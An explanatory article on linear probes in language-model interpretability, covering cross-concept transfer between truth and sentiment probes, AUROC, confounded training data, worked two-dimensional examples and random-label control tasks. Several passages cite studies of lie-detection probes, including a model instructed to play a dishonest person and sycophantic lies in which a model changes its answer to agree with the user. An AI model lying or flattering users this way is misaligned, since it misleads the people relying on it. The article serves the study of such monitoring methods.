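# Testing a probe for one concept on another: what transfer shows about how language models represent truth, sentiment and value

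## How a probe for one concept is tested on another

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes many numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One of their standard tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses some of the numbers to predict a label for the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is favourable. When a probe predicts the label well on texts outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the concept behind the label.

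To test cross-concept transfer, a researcher trains a probe on labels for one concept, such as truth, and then scores it against labels for another, such as sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). If the truth probe also separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the model may represent truth and sentiment partly in the same way. Alternatively, the true statements in the training data may have been more positive in tone than the false ones, in which case the probe was partly a sentiment probe from the start. Sentiment would then be a confound, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in a dataset and that a probe can pick up in place of the intended concept.

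### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since each layer adds to what is already there, information from an early layer can persist into later ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one word position, and in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B it has 8,192 entries.

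A ten-token sentence has ten activations at every layer, and researchers have to choose which to probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the punctuation mark at the end of each statement. They chose that position based on experiments in which they swapped activations between runs of the model. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted their probes at the adjective in a template film review, though they found that the model also represents sentiment at commas and other tokens with no emotional content of their own. Another common choice is to average the activations over all the tokens.

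An activation with 8,192 entries is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Researchers who use linear probes assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. They call this the linear representation hypothesis. One point can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on "Matterhorn" as well. The hypothesis is false in its strong form, which covers all concepts. For instance, models place the days of the week on a circle, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The weak form covers only some concepts, so researchers need to check it for each concept and each model.

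The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Probes for grammatical properties followed in the second half of that decade. By 2023 several groups had trained probes for truth, and the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had objected that some of them failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark's study of truth and Tigges and colleagues' study of sentiment both appeared that October. In the published version of the sentiment study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues found that removing the sentiment direction from a model's activations cut its accuracy at classifying reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. It is less clear why a truth direction arises. In *Emergence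 of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a network that separates true from false can predict the next words better. Their one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later developed the separation.

### Three ways to fit a probe

A linear probe computes a score from an activation h:

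score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and w·h means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. The number b shifts every score by the same amount. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts the positive class. The weights form a vector in the same space as the activations, so they define a direction in that space, called the probe direction.

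Researchers limit the probe to a weighted sum because a more flexible classifier could succeed by learning a complicated boundary that matches no direction in the space, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) points out. Even a weighted sum has thousands of weights and can memorise a small dataset, so careful studies also train probes on random labels, a check called a control task.

Logistic regression is the most common way to choose w. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. When some direction separates the training classes perfectly, which happens easily with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, the method moves towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

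The difference-of-means probe needs no such adjustment. It takes the mean activation of the positive class, subtracts the mean of the negative class, and uses the result as w. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it for spread:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose activations had just two uncorrelated entries, the class means differed by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second, and the variances were 1 and 4. The difference-of-means weights are then (2, 1). Linear discriminant analysis divides by the variances and arrives at (2, 0.25), because the second entry is noisy.

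That correction improves the classifier on data of the same kind, but it can hide the direction the researcher wants to find. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not at right angles. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the unrelated feature, by an amount that depends on how much that feature varies in the training set. They also prove that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis find the same direction when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. The unrelated feature will vary differently in a new dataset, so the tilt may make the probe less accurate there. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the covariance correction when they tested on held-out statements from the training dataset, and dropped it for other datasets.

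The choice between logistic regression and difference of means matters more in some cases than in others. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two methods' directions for sentiment, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classified true and false statements about equally well in the larger Llama 2 models, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations changed the model's answers more in most of their comparisons.

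### Two datasets, two probes, four scores

To test truth against sentiment, a researcher collects statements with true/false labels and reviews with favourable/unfavourable labels, and sets part of each collection aside for testing. The same model then processes every text, and the researcher saves the activation at one layer, the same for both datasets. A weight that suits one layer's activations need not suit another's. The training part of each dataset yields one probe. Scoring both probes on both test parts gives four numbers, which make up a transfer matrix:

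| Probe trained on | Tested on statements | Tested on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Truth labels | Check that the truth probe works | Transfer from truth to sentiment |
| Sentiment labels | Transfer from sentiment to truth | Check that the sentiment probe works |

The scores to check first are those on the diagonal, where each probe is tested on its own concept. If the truth probe cannot separate true from false held-out statements, its failure on reviews is not evidence about how truth and sentiment are related. Each diagonal score is also a practical ceiling for the other scores in its column. A middling score for the sentiment probe on reviews suggests that sentiment is hard to read linearly at that layer, so there is little reason to expect the truth probe to do well there. Marks and Tegmark included this kind of benchmark by fitting a logistic-regression probe directly on each test set.

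The two transfer scores can differ, because one depends on how the reviews spread out along the truth direction and the other on how the statements spread out along the sentiment direction.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes the matrix of scores to expect when concepts are independent. It uses probes for particular values of a concept, such as "science" for the subject of a text. Each probe should score high on its own value (the diagonal), at chance on values of other concepts, and below chance on other values of the same concept, because a text labelled with one subject is not labelled with another.

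### AUROC and the trouble with accuracy

Most studies in this area score their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three favourable reviews score 5, 4 and 1 and two unfavourable ones score 3 and 0, there are six pairs. The favourable review scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe with no information gets 0.5.

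An AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, because reversing the sign of every weight in the probe reverses the ranking and turns 0.1 into 0.9. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on reviews would separate favourable from unfavourable ones very well, but it would place the unfavourable ones on the "true" side. The distance from 0.5 shows how well the probe separates the two classes, and whether the score is above or below 0.5 shows the direction of the relation. Averaging cells of the matrix can therefore mislead badly, since 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, which is chance level.

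Rankings are sometimes reversed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a lie probe on a dataset in which the model was instructed to play a dishonest person. False statements followed this instruction, so true ones were labelled as lies. The probe scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is easier to explain than AUROC but less suited to transfer, because it depends on the threshold. If the truth probe gives favourable reviews scores between 6 and 8 and unfavourable ones between 3 and 5, the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1. But every score is above the threshold of zero, so the probe labels every review positive and gets half of them right. The errors arise only because reviews, as a kind of text, score higher on the probe than statements do.

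Even within one concept, a probe's ranking can transfer to new text when its threshold does not. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct from incorrect medical answers. In one small model, Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on textbook-style text ranked answers about as well in a patient's style (AUROC 0.75) as in textbook style (0.73). But across the models, accuracy at a fixed threshold ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 on textbook style and from 0.54 to 0.68 on the other styles, and a threshold tuned on one style did not work on another. Subtracting each dataset's mean activation before scoring, as Marks and Tegmark did throughout, partly fixes this.

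There is a formula that shows what AUROC depends on. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, define the signal-to-noise ratio of a probe direction as

SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

where δ is the difference between the two class means in the test data and Σ is the covariance within the test classes. The top line measures how far apart the classes lie along w, and the bottom line how widely each class spreads along w. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, then

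AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A ratio of 0 gives 0.5, a ratio of 1 gives 0.76, a ratio of 2 gives 0.92, and a ratio of −1 gives 0.24. (In the example with two entries, difference of means reaches 0.89 and linear discriminant analysis 0.93.) The shift b appears nowhere. Nor does the concept on which the researcher trained the probe, except through w. So the transfer score from truth to sentiment comes down to how far apart favourable and unfavourable reviews lie along the truth direction, measured against their spread, and the formula is indifferent to the reason for the gap.

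### Transfer within a concept

When a probe is trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the dataset changes but the concept stays the same, because both sets are labeled for truth. Testing the truth probe on reviews is a different experiment, and its result is nearly impossible to interpret unless the probe has also been tested on another dataset about truth.

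Probes often fail to transfer even when the concept stays the same. The evidence on truth is mixed. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its counterparts with "smaller") reached over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, which share little with the comparisons except being true or false. Transfer looks worse in lie detection. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. More training data made transfer slightly worse on average, by 0.015 to 0.028, while performance on the original type kept rising. A near-perfect score on the type of data a probe was trained on therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the general concept.

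Suppose a truth probe scores 0.65 on reviews. If it scores 0.98 on statements about new topics, it detects something that true statements share across subjects, and its overlap with sentiment is real but modest by comparison. If it scores 0.67 on new topics, it does about as well on sentiment as on truth outside its training set. The probe then probably detects some peculiarity of its training statements, and the 0.65 is weak evidence about truth in general. Similarly, a chance score on reviews is evidence that truth and sentiment are independent only if the probe works on truth elsewhere. Testing the probe on a second source of sentiment labels shows whether the result depends on the vocabulary and style of one set of film reviews.

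A probe's score may also drop on a new dataset because the target is harder to predict there, even if the model's representation is undamaged. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers on a statistical task where the best achievable prediction is known exactly. When the data changed, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe achieved 0.82 of the possible improvement over a simple baseline, compared with 0.78 before the change. For truth and sentiment, the exact ceiling is unknown, so a transfer matrix has to use the score of a probe trained on the test dataset's own labels instead.

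### What "entangled" can mean

Researchers call two concepts entangled when the model's representations of them overlap, so that reading or changing one also reads or changes the other. This description covers at least three claims, and transfer gives more evidence about some of them than others. Lee and colleagues report that Kiho Park and colleagues distinguished three similar claims about single concepts: that all instances of a concept lie in a common subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

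The simplest claim is that truth and sentiment share a direction. One might check this by computing the cosine between the two probe directions, but the plain cosine is a poor guide. It gives every dimension equal weight, while activations vary mainly along a few: fewer than 100 of the 8,192, in Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues' data. Two probes can differ wildly in dimensions where nothing varies and still rank every text alike. Weighting by the covariance C of all the test activations, both classes together, removes the problem:

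similarity = wₐᵀCw_b / (√(wₐᵀCwₐ) · √(w_bᵀCw_b))

This quantity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores over the test texts. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte compared it with transfer AUROC for truth, gender and general language tasks in several models, and a linear fit explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition. With the plain cosine, the figure was as low as 6%. The relation is looser for difference-of-means probes, at 79%. Transfer is therefore fairly direct evidence of whether two probes read a common direction, but only on the texts in the test. If a confound makes two features correlate in those texts, the scores will correlate whether or not the model links the features elsewhere.

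A weaker claim is that the subspaces overlap. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and a concept may need more than one. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the concern that a single direction does not fully capture sentiment. A model might encode truth along axes 1 and 2 and sentiment along axes 2 and 3. If the truth probe relies on axis 1 and the sentiment probe on axis 3, transfer is at chance even though the concepts share axis 2, so low transfer cannot rule out overlap. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for factual truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. They take this as proof that a general truth direction exists. However, a joint probe can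 also succeed by adding up several unrelated directions. Distinguishing these explanations takes further experiments, such as erasing one concept's directions and testing what remains.

The claim that matters most in practice is that truth and sentiment jointly affect behaviour, so that pushing activations along the truth direction would also change how positive the model's text is. Transfer has almost no bearing on this claim, because a probe only reads activations and doesn't change them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network feed a probe and which feed the model's output. Disabling parts that fed only the probe made its score collapse but seldom changed the output, while disabling parts that fed only the output usually changed the output but barely affected the probe's score. Similarly, a direction that reads truth well can be a poor one for steering. When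 Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues steered a model along the direction that read truth across all their domains, its performance got slightly worse, whereas directions specific to one domain raised its confidence in correct answers.

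## A worked example: similar transfer scores from different causes

A constructed example shows that overlapping representations can produce nearly the same transfer score as confounded training data. Its activations have two entries instead of thousands, so a reader can check every number by hand.

Each activation is the sum of a shift for truth, a shift for sentiment and some noise:

h = ½tδT + ½sδS + noise

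Here t is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for a positive tone and −1 for a negative one. The vector δT is therefore the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts with the same tone, and δS is the corresponding difference for sentiment. The noise is Gaussian, with the same covariance Σ for every text. In all the cases below Σ is the identity matrix, so the noise in each of the two entries has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the noise in the other.

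### Deriving the AUROC

The formula that links AUROC to the signal-to-noise ratio, here written d, follows in a few steps. Draw one favourable and one unfavourable review at random, score both with a probe direction w, and subtract the second score from the first. On average the difference is w·δS. Each score has variance wᵀΣw, and the variances of independent draws add up, so the difference has variance 2wᵀΣw. AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero:

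AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d = w·δS / √(wᵀΣw)

*ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández, 2024) derives the more general version, in which the two classes may have different covariances and their sum replaces 2Σ.

When Σ is the identity, the bottom line of d is just the length of w, and the expression simplifies to

d = |δS| cos θ

where |δS| is the length of the sentiment difference and θ is the angle between w and δS. So a transfer score mixes up how strongly the model represents sentiment with how closely the probe lines up with it.

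The derivation assumes that each class follows a single Gaussian distribution. This requires truth to be constant across the sentiment test set, for instance because all the reviews are accurate. If truth varies, a truth probe's scores spread out within each sentiment class, which lowers the AUROC.

### Overlapping directions

Let δT = (2, 0) and δS = (1, √3), or about (1, 1.73). Both vectors have length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.5. A difference-of-means truth probe, trained on statements that all have the same tone, has w = (2, 0). On truth its d is 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. On sentiment d is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the AUROC is 0.76. (If half the reviews were false, independently of sentiment, it would be 0.69.)

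In this model the two concepts do overlap, since going from an unfavourable to a favourable review moves the activation half as far along the truth direction as going from a false to a true statement does. But the truth probe's score of 0.76 on sentiment doesn't determine the angle between the two directions. If δS were (1, 0), sentiment would point in exactly the same direction as truth at half the strength, and the truth probe would still score 0.76. Neuroscientists run the same kind of test on brain recordings, and Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, warn that moderate overlap with a strong signal and identical representations with a weak one can produce the same transfer value. Here the two cases differ in the sentiment probe's score on its own concept, which is 0.92 in the first model and 0.76 in the second.

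### Orthogonal directions and confounded data

Now let δT = (2, 0) and δS = (0, 2). Truth affects only the first entry and sentiment only the second, so an ideal truth probe scores 0.5 on reviews. But suppose half the training statements are true, and 90% of the true statements are positive and 90% of the false ones are negative. The average true statement then has a second entry of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the average false one has −0.8. The difference-of-means probe becomes (2, 1.6).

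The general rule, when each label splits the training set in half, is

w = δT + rδS

where r is the correlation between the two sets of labels, here 0.8. On sentiment the probe has d = 3.2/2.56 = 1.25 and an AUROC of 0.81, which is higher than the 0.76 that came from real overlap. With labels that agree in 79% of examples, the score would be 0.76. Even 60% agreement, which a researcher could easily overlook, gives 0.61.

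Testing on held-out statements from the same collection favors the confounded probe. It scores 0.95 on truth, while a probe along the pure truth direction scores 0.92, because tone helps predict truth in that collection. A researcher who picks the probe with the best held-out score will pick the wrong one. The confounded probe's score drops to 0.87 on statements that all have the same tone, and to 0.64 where 90% of true statements are negative and 90% of false ones are positive.

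A probe for truth can also rely on tone, even when truth alone is enough to classify every training example. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove the general result in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that each concept has its own entries in the activation and that the target concept's entries separate the classes perfectly. A classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes, as logistic regression does on such data when trained for long enough, still puts weight on the other concept's entries if those entries separate the examples closest to the boundary. The extra weight widens the gap without improving accuracy on the training examples. Because only the closest examples matter, the two concepts need not be correlated across the whole dataset.

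Linear discriminant analysis doesn't fix the confounded probe either. Tone still varies somewhat among the true statements, and the method treats this variation as noise, so it reduces the second weight from 1.6 to 1.18. The resulting probe scores 0.76 on sentiment for a model with orthogonal representations, the same to two decimals as for the model with a cosine of 0.5.

### A fitting method that hides overlap

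The fitting method can also push a score down. Go back to the overlapping directions, δT = (2, 0) and δS = (1, 1.73), and let the training statements contain every combination of truth and tone equally often. The labels are now uncorrelated, and difference of means still gives (2, 0). Linear discriminant analysis, however, divides by the covariance within the true and false classes, and that covariance now includes the variation in sentiment:

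Σ + ¼δSδSᵀ = [1.25, 0.43; 0.43, 1.75]

Multiplying δT by the inverse of this matrix gives w = (1.75, −0.43). The negative second weight cancels part of what sentiment adds to the first entry. On sentiment, d falls to 0.55 and the AUROC to 0.65.

In return, the truth score on held-out statements of the same mix rises from 0.90 to 0.91. The two probes' sentiment scores differ more when sentiment is stronger. If the sentiment difference were four times as long and at the same angle, the difference-of-means truth probe would score above 0.99 on sentiment and the discriminant probe 0.58. A researcher who reported only the 0.58 would conclude that truth and sentiment are nearly independent. Marks and Tegmark warned of the same tilt in logistic regression.

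The two probes measure different things, so neither is mistaken. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroimaging to distinguish them. A filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Linear discriminant analysis finds the filter, and difference of means finds the pattern. The paper favors the pattern for specifying a concept. Its results on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird tends to go with the background, improved steadily as the direction used moved from filter to pattern. The pattern is also the more natural choice for studying entanglement in the sense of a shared direction. The filter is more relevant to someone who wants a truth detector that tone doesn't disturb.

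A researcher who has only the filter can recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance of all the training activations. In this example, that turns (1.75, −0.43) into (3.75, 0), which points exactly along δT. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) made this conversion for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The converted directions had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of class means. This is nearly guaranteed mathematically, because the two directions match exactly for linear discriminant analysis. The raw weights had median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with the converted directions, which suggests that the tilt in real models can be far larger than the 14 degrees in this example. The raw weights were also less stable than the patterns. When each probe was trained five times on different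 subsets of the questions, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the raw weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

### Why transfer can be better in one direction

Suppose the cosine is 0.5 again, but |δT| = 2 and |δS| = 4, so the model represents sentiment twice as strongly as truth. With difference-of-means probes and no confound, the transfer matrix is:

| Probe trained on | Tested on truth | Tested on sentiment |
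|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | Above 0.99 |

The truth probe works as well on sentiment as on truth, while the sentiment probe does much worse on truth than on sentiment. The scores differ only because the test classes lie further apart for sentiment. The angle between the probes is the same whichever probe is transferred, and neither concept contains the other or is a special case of it.

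Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, describe a study in which a classifier trained on brain responses to digits could tell numbers of dots apart, but not the reverse. The study's researchers took this as support for a theory in which only a subset of the neurons that respond to dots also respond to digits. To test this kind of reasoning, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck simulated two datasets with identical response patterns but different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the noise levels were far apart. They also found that asymmetry can arise at equal noise levels when one set of informative measurements is a subset of the other. Asymmetry can therefore result from either containment or a difference in signal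 strength, and researchers should usually consider signal strength first.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) provides a similar case in language models. It tested probes for eight emotions on texts full of emotional keywords and on clinical vignettes without them. In the instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, transfer from vignettes to keyword texts reached an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.81 the other way. The paper concludes that the keyword-free representation is purer and includes what keywords provide. However, probes trained and tested on keyword texts scored 0.999, compared with 0.933 for vignettes, so emotion was also easier to read from the keyword texts. In the larger models this gap shrank to between one and two points and the asymmetry in transfer also shrank, as expected if signal strength were the cause. The paper's interpretation may still be right, but these scores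 don't establish it.

To correct for signal strength, we can convert each AUROC to d, using d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and divide it by the d of the probe trained on the test concept itself. In the matrix above, truth to sentiment gives 2/4 and sentiment to truth gives 1/2, so both directions recover the cosine of 0.5. With correlated noise and the best possible probe as the reference, the ratio is a covariance-weighted cosine. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction reverses the asymmetry, giving 0.46 from vignettes to keyword texts and 0.58 from keyword texts to vignettes. These figures are rough because the scores average over eight emotions and d changes very quickly as AUROC approaches 1.

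The reference score has to come from held-out texts, because a fitted direction overstates the separation between classes on its own training data. Zhang (2026) gives a formula for this overstatement in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*. For a direction with 100 entries, fitted to 500 examples per class with no real difference between the classes, the overstatement corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68.

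Sandhaeger and Siegel propose a related correction, based on a measure of distance between classes that is the same whichever concept the probe is trained on. In this example, the measure is the dot product δT·δS = 4. If truth and sentiment had the same direction, it would be 8, the geometric mean of the within-concept values 4 and 16. The overlap is therefore 4/8, again one half. Many earlier studies used the smaller within-concept value as the reference. Here that value is 4, the same as the observed transfer, which would wrongly suggest that truth and sentiment share one direction.

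### Telling the causes apart

The most useful remedy is to balance the training data. A researcher writes equal numbers of statements for each of the four combinations of truth and tone:

| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| True | Vaccines have saved millions of lives. | The Titanic sank and many passengers died. |
| False | The Titanic arrived safely to cheering crowds. | Vaccines have killed most people who received them. |

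With equal cells the label correlation r is zero, so the term rδS disappears and difference of means returns δT. When the cells are unequal, averaging the four cell means gives the same result, but less precisely because the rare cells contain few examples. In a set of 1,000 statements with 90% agreement, the two rare cells hold only 50 statements each. Balancing the cells protects logistic regression less, given Kumar and colleagues' proof, because the few examples near the boundary can still be unbalanced.

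Marks and Tegmark used a looser version of this remedy. In their statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with how probable the text was under Llama 2 70B. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63. Training a probe on both sets together offsets much of the confound, and on average this improved transfer to other datasets.

The next table shows the three constructed cases with equal signal strength, using difference of means and balanced data. In the confounded case, the sentiment probe is assumed to come from a separate set of reviews in which truth doesn't vary.

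| Cause | Truth to sentiment | Sentiment to truth | Truth to sentiment, balanced data and difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Confounded truth data | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap hidden by discriminant analysis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Testing transfer in both directions reveals the confound even before the data is rebalanced, because only the truth probe has picked up the other concept. This works only if the two training sets come from different sources. If the same texts supply both kinds of label, both probes pick up the correlation and transfer scores are 0.81 in both directions. On balanced data, a large gap between two fitting methods, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis, is a sign that the probe directions overlap and that linear discriminant analysis is cancelling the overlap.

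A finer test uses the four cells to score the truth probe on sentiment separately for true and false texts. In the constructed model the two scores are equal because the shifts add. Unequal scores in a real model could point to features that combine the two concepts.

Balancing truth against tone does not control for a third property that correlates with both truth and sentiment. True statements may be more familiar to the model than false ones, and favourable reviews may use more familiar phrases than unfavourable ones. The first entry in the overlapping case would then represent familiarity, and the truth probe would still score 0.76 on sentiment after every correction described here.

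## Random-label controls for part-of-speech probes

The probes in the worked example had two weights each, but a probe on real activations has thousands and can score highly by memorising which words go with which label. The usual check for this comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech and asked how much of the accuracy came from the model's activations and how much from the probe's own training.

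### A random tag for every word

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb". The right tag depends on context as well as the word, since "run" can be a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose two recurrent layers process each sentence in both directions.

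Their control task uses the same sentences and set of tags but assigns the tags at random. They drew one tag for each distinct word, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and used it wherever the word appeared. If they drew the adverb tag for "run", every "run" in the training and test sets was labelled an adverb. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to identify each word from its activation and store that word's tag in its weights. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

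Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. (In steering experiments the same word means something else, namely how far an intervention leaves other properties alone.) The main results for ELMo, in per cent, were:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
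| First layer | The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the network are almost tied on real tags, but the network also learned nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech than the linear probe's score is. The network also often tagged singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and for names, which a linear probe is less able to do. But a linear probe can also memorise a great deal, since this one got 71.2% of the random tags right.

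Some ways of restricting a probe raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, and a similar limit on the linear probe raised it from 26.0 to 33.0. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped with tagging, though only at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random entries during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not help, and with two hidden layers it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

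The comparison between layers has most influenced how people read probe scores. Earlier studies had found slightly better tagging from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the table shows the same, by 0.6 points. But selectivity is 5.4 points higher for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang explain that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and guess its tag from that. The second layer also barely beats untrained layers on real tags (96.6 against 96.3), but its selectivity is more than ten points higher.

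### Random tags can be easy for another reason

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which selectivity led to the wrong conclusion. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2, logistic regression and a neural network, with a method that trains a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the text, so that the model itself outputs the tag. On random tags, the prefix method reached 74.5% accuracy, the neural network 69.6% and logistic regression 48.8%, which made the prefix method the least selective of the three.

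Yet the prefix method learned the least on its own when tested on GPT-2 with random weights. It got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the network probe still reached 47.9%.

To resolve the contradiction, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the randomised model. Accuracy on random tags fell to 7.7% for the prefix method, 45.7% for the network and 35.8% for logistic regression. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, these figures should not have changed much. They conclude that control accuracy also depends on the activations. Pre-trained activations probably make words easier to tell apart, which helps a probe learn any labels attached to words, including random ones.

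The objection is sound, though Hewitt and Liang already assume that control accuracy varies with the activations when they compare layers. It means that a control score can't be treated as a property of the probe alone. It is still reasonable to compare two ordinary probes on the same activations. The prefix method is harder to compare with a probe because it changes the model's processing, whereas a probe takes the activations as they are.

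### Shuffled labels in 2026

Many recent studies use a simpler control: they shuffle the labels across individual texts, retrain the probe and test it on held-out texts. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way task in 13 models. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance.

That result is less informative than it looks. A probe can apply what it memorises from Hewitt and Liang's random tags to the test set, because each word keeps the same tag. Labels shuffled text by text have no pattern that carries over to new texts, so even a probe with an enormous capacity to memorise should score at chance. The shuffle does catch other faults, such as a score that comes from the frequency of the labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), network probes for the colour of an object put the right answer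 among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in six models. But there were only about eight colours, and the control probes did as well or better, so the study rejected all six results.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that word-level control tasks don't apply to its probes because no word in its test set occurs in the training set. This is correct as far as memorising words goes, but datasets of true and false statements often repeat the same countries, people and sentence templates, so memorisation remains a concern for probes trained on them.

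The best recent control tasks preserve the shortcut that worries the researcher. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes on activations from step-by-step answers. It labelled an activation positive if copying it into a run without intermediate steps made the model answer correctly. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. The study used two controls for this:

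- The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so only a probe that can recover the position will succeed.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but nothing else about the labels survives.

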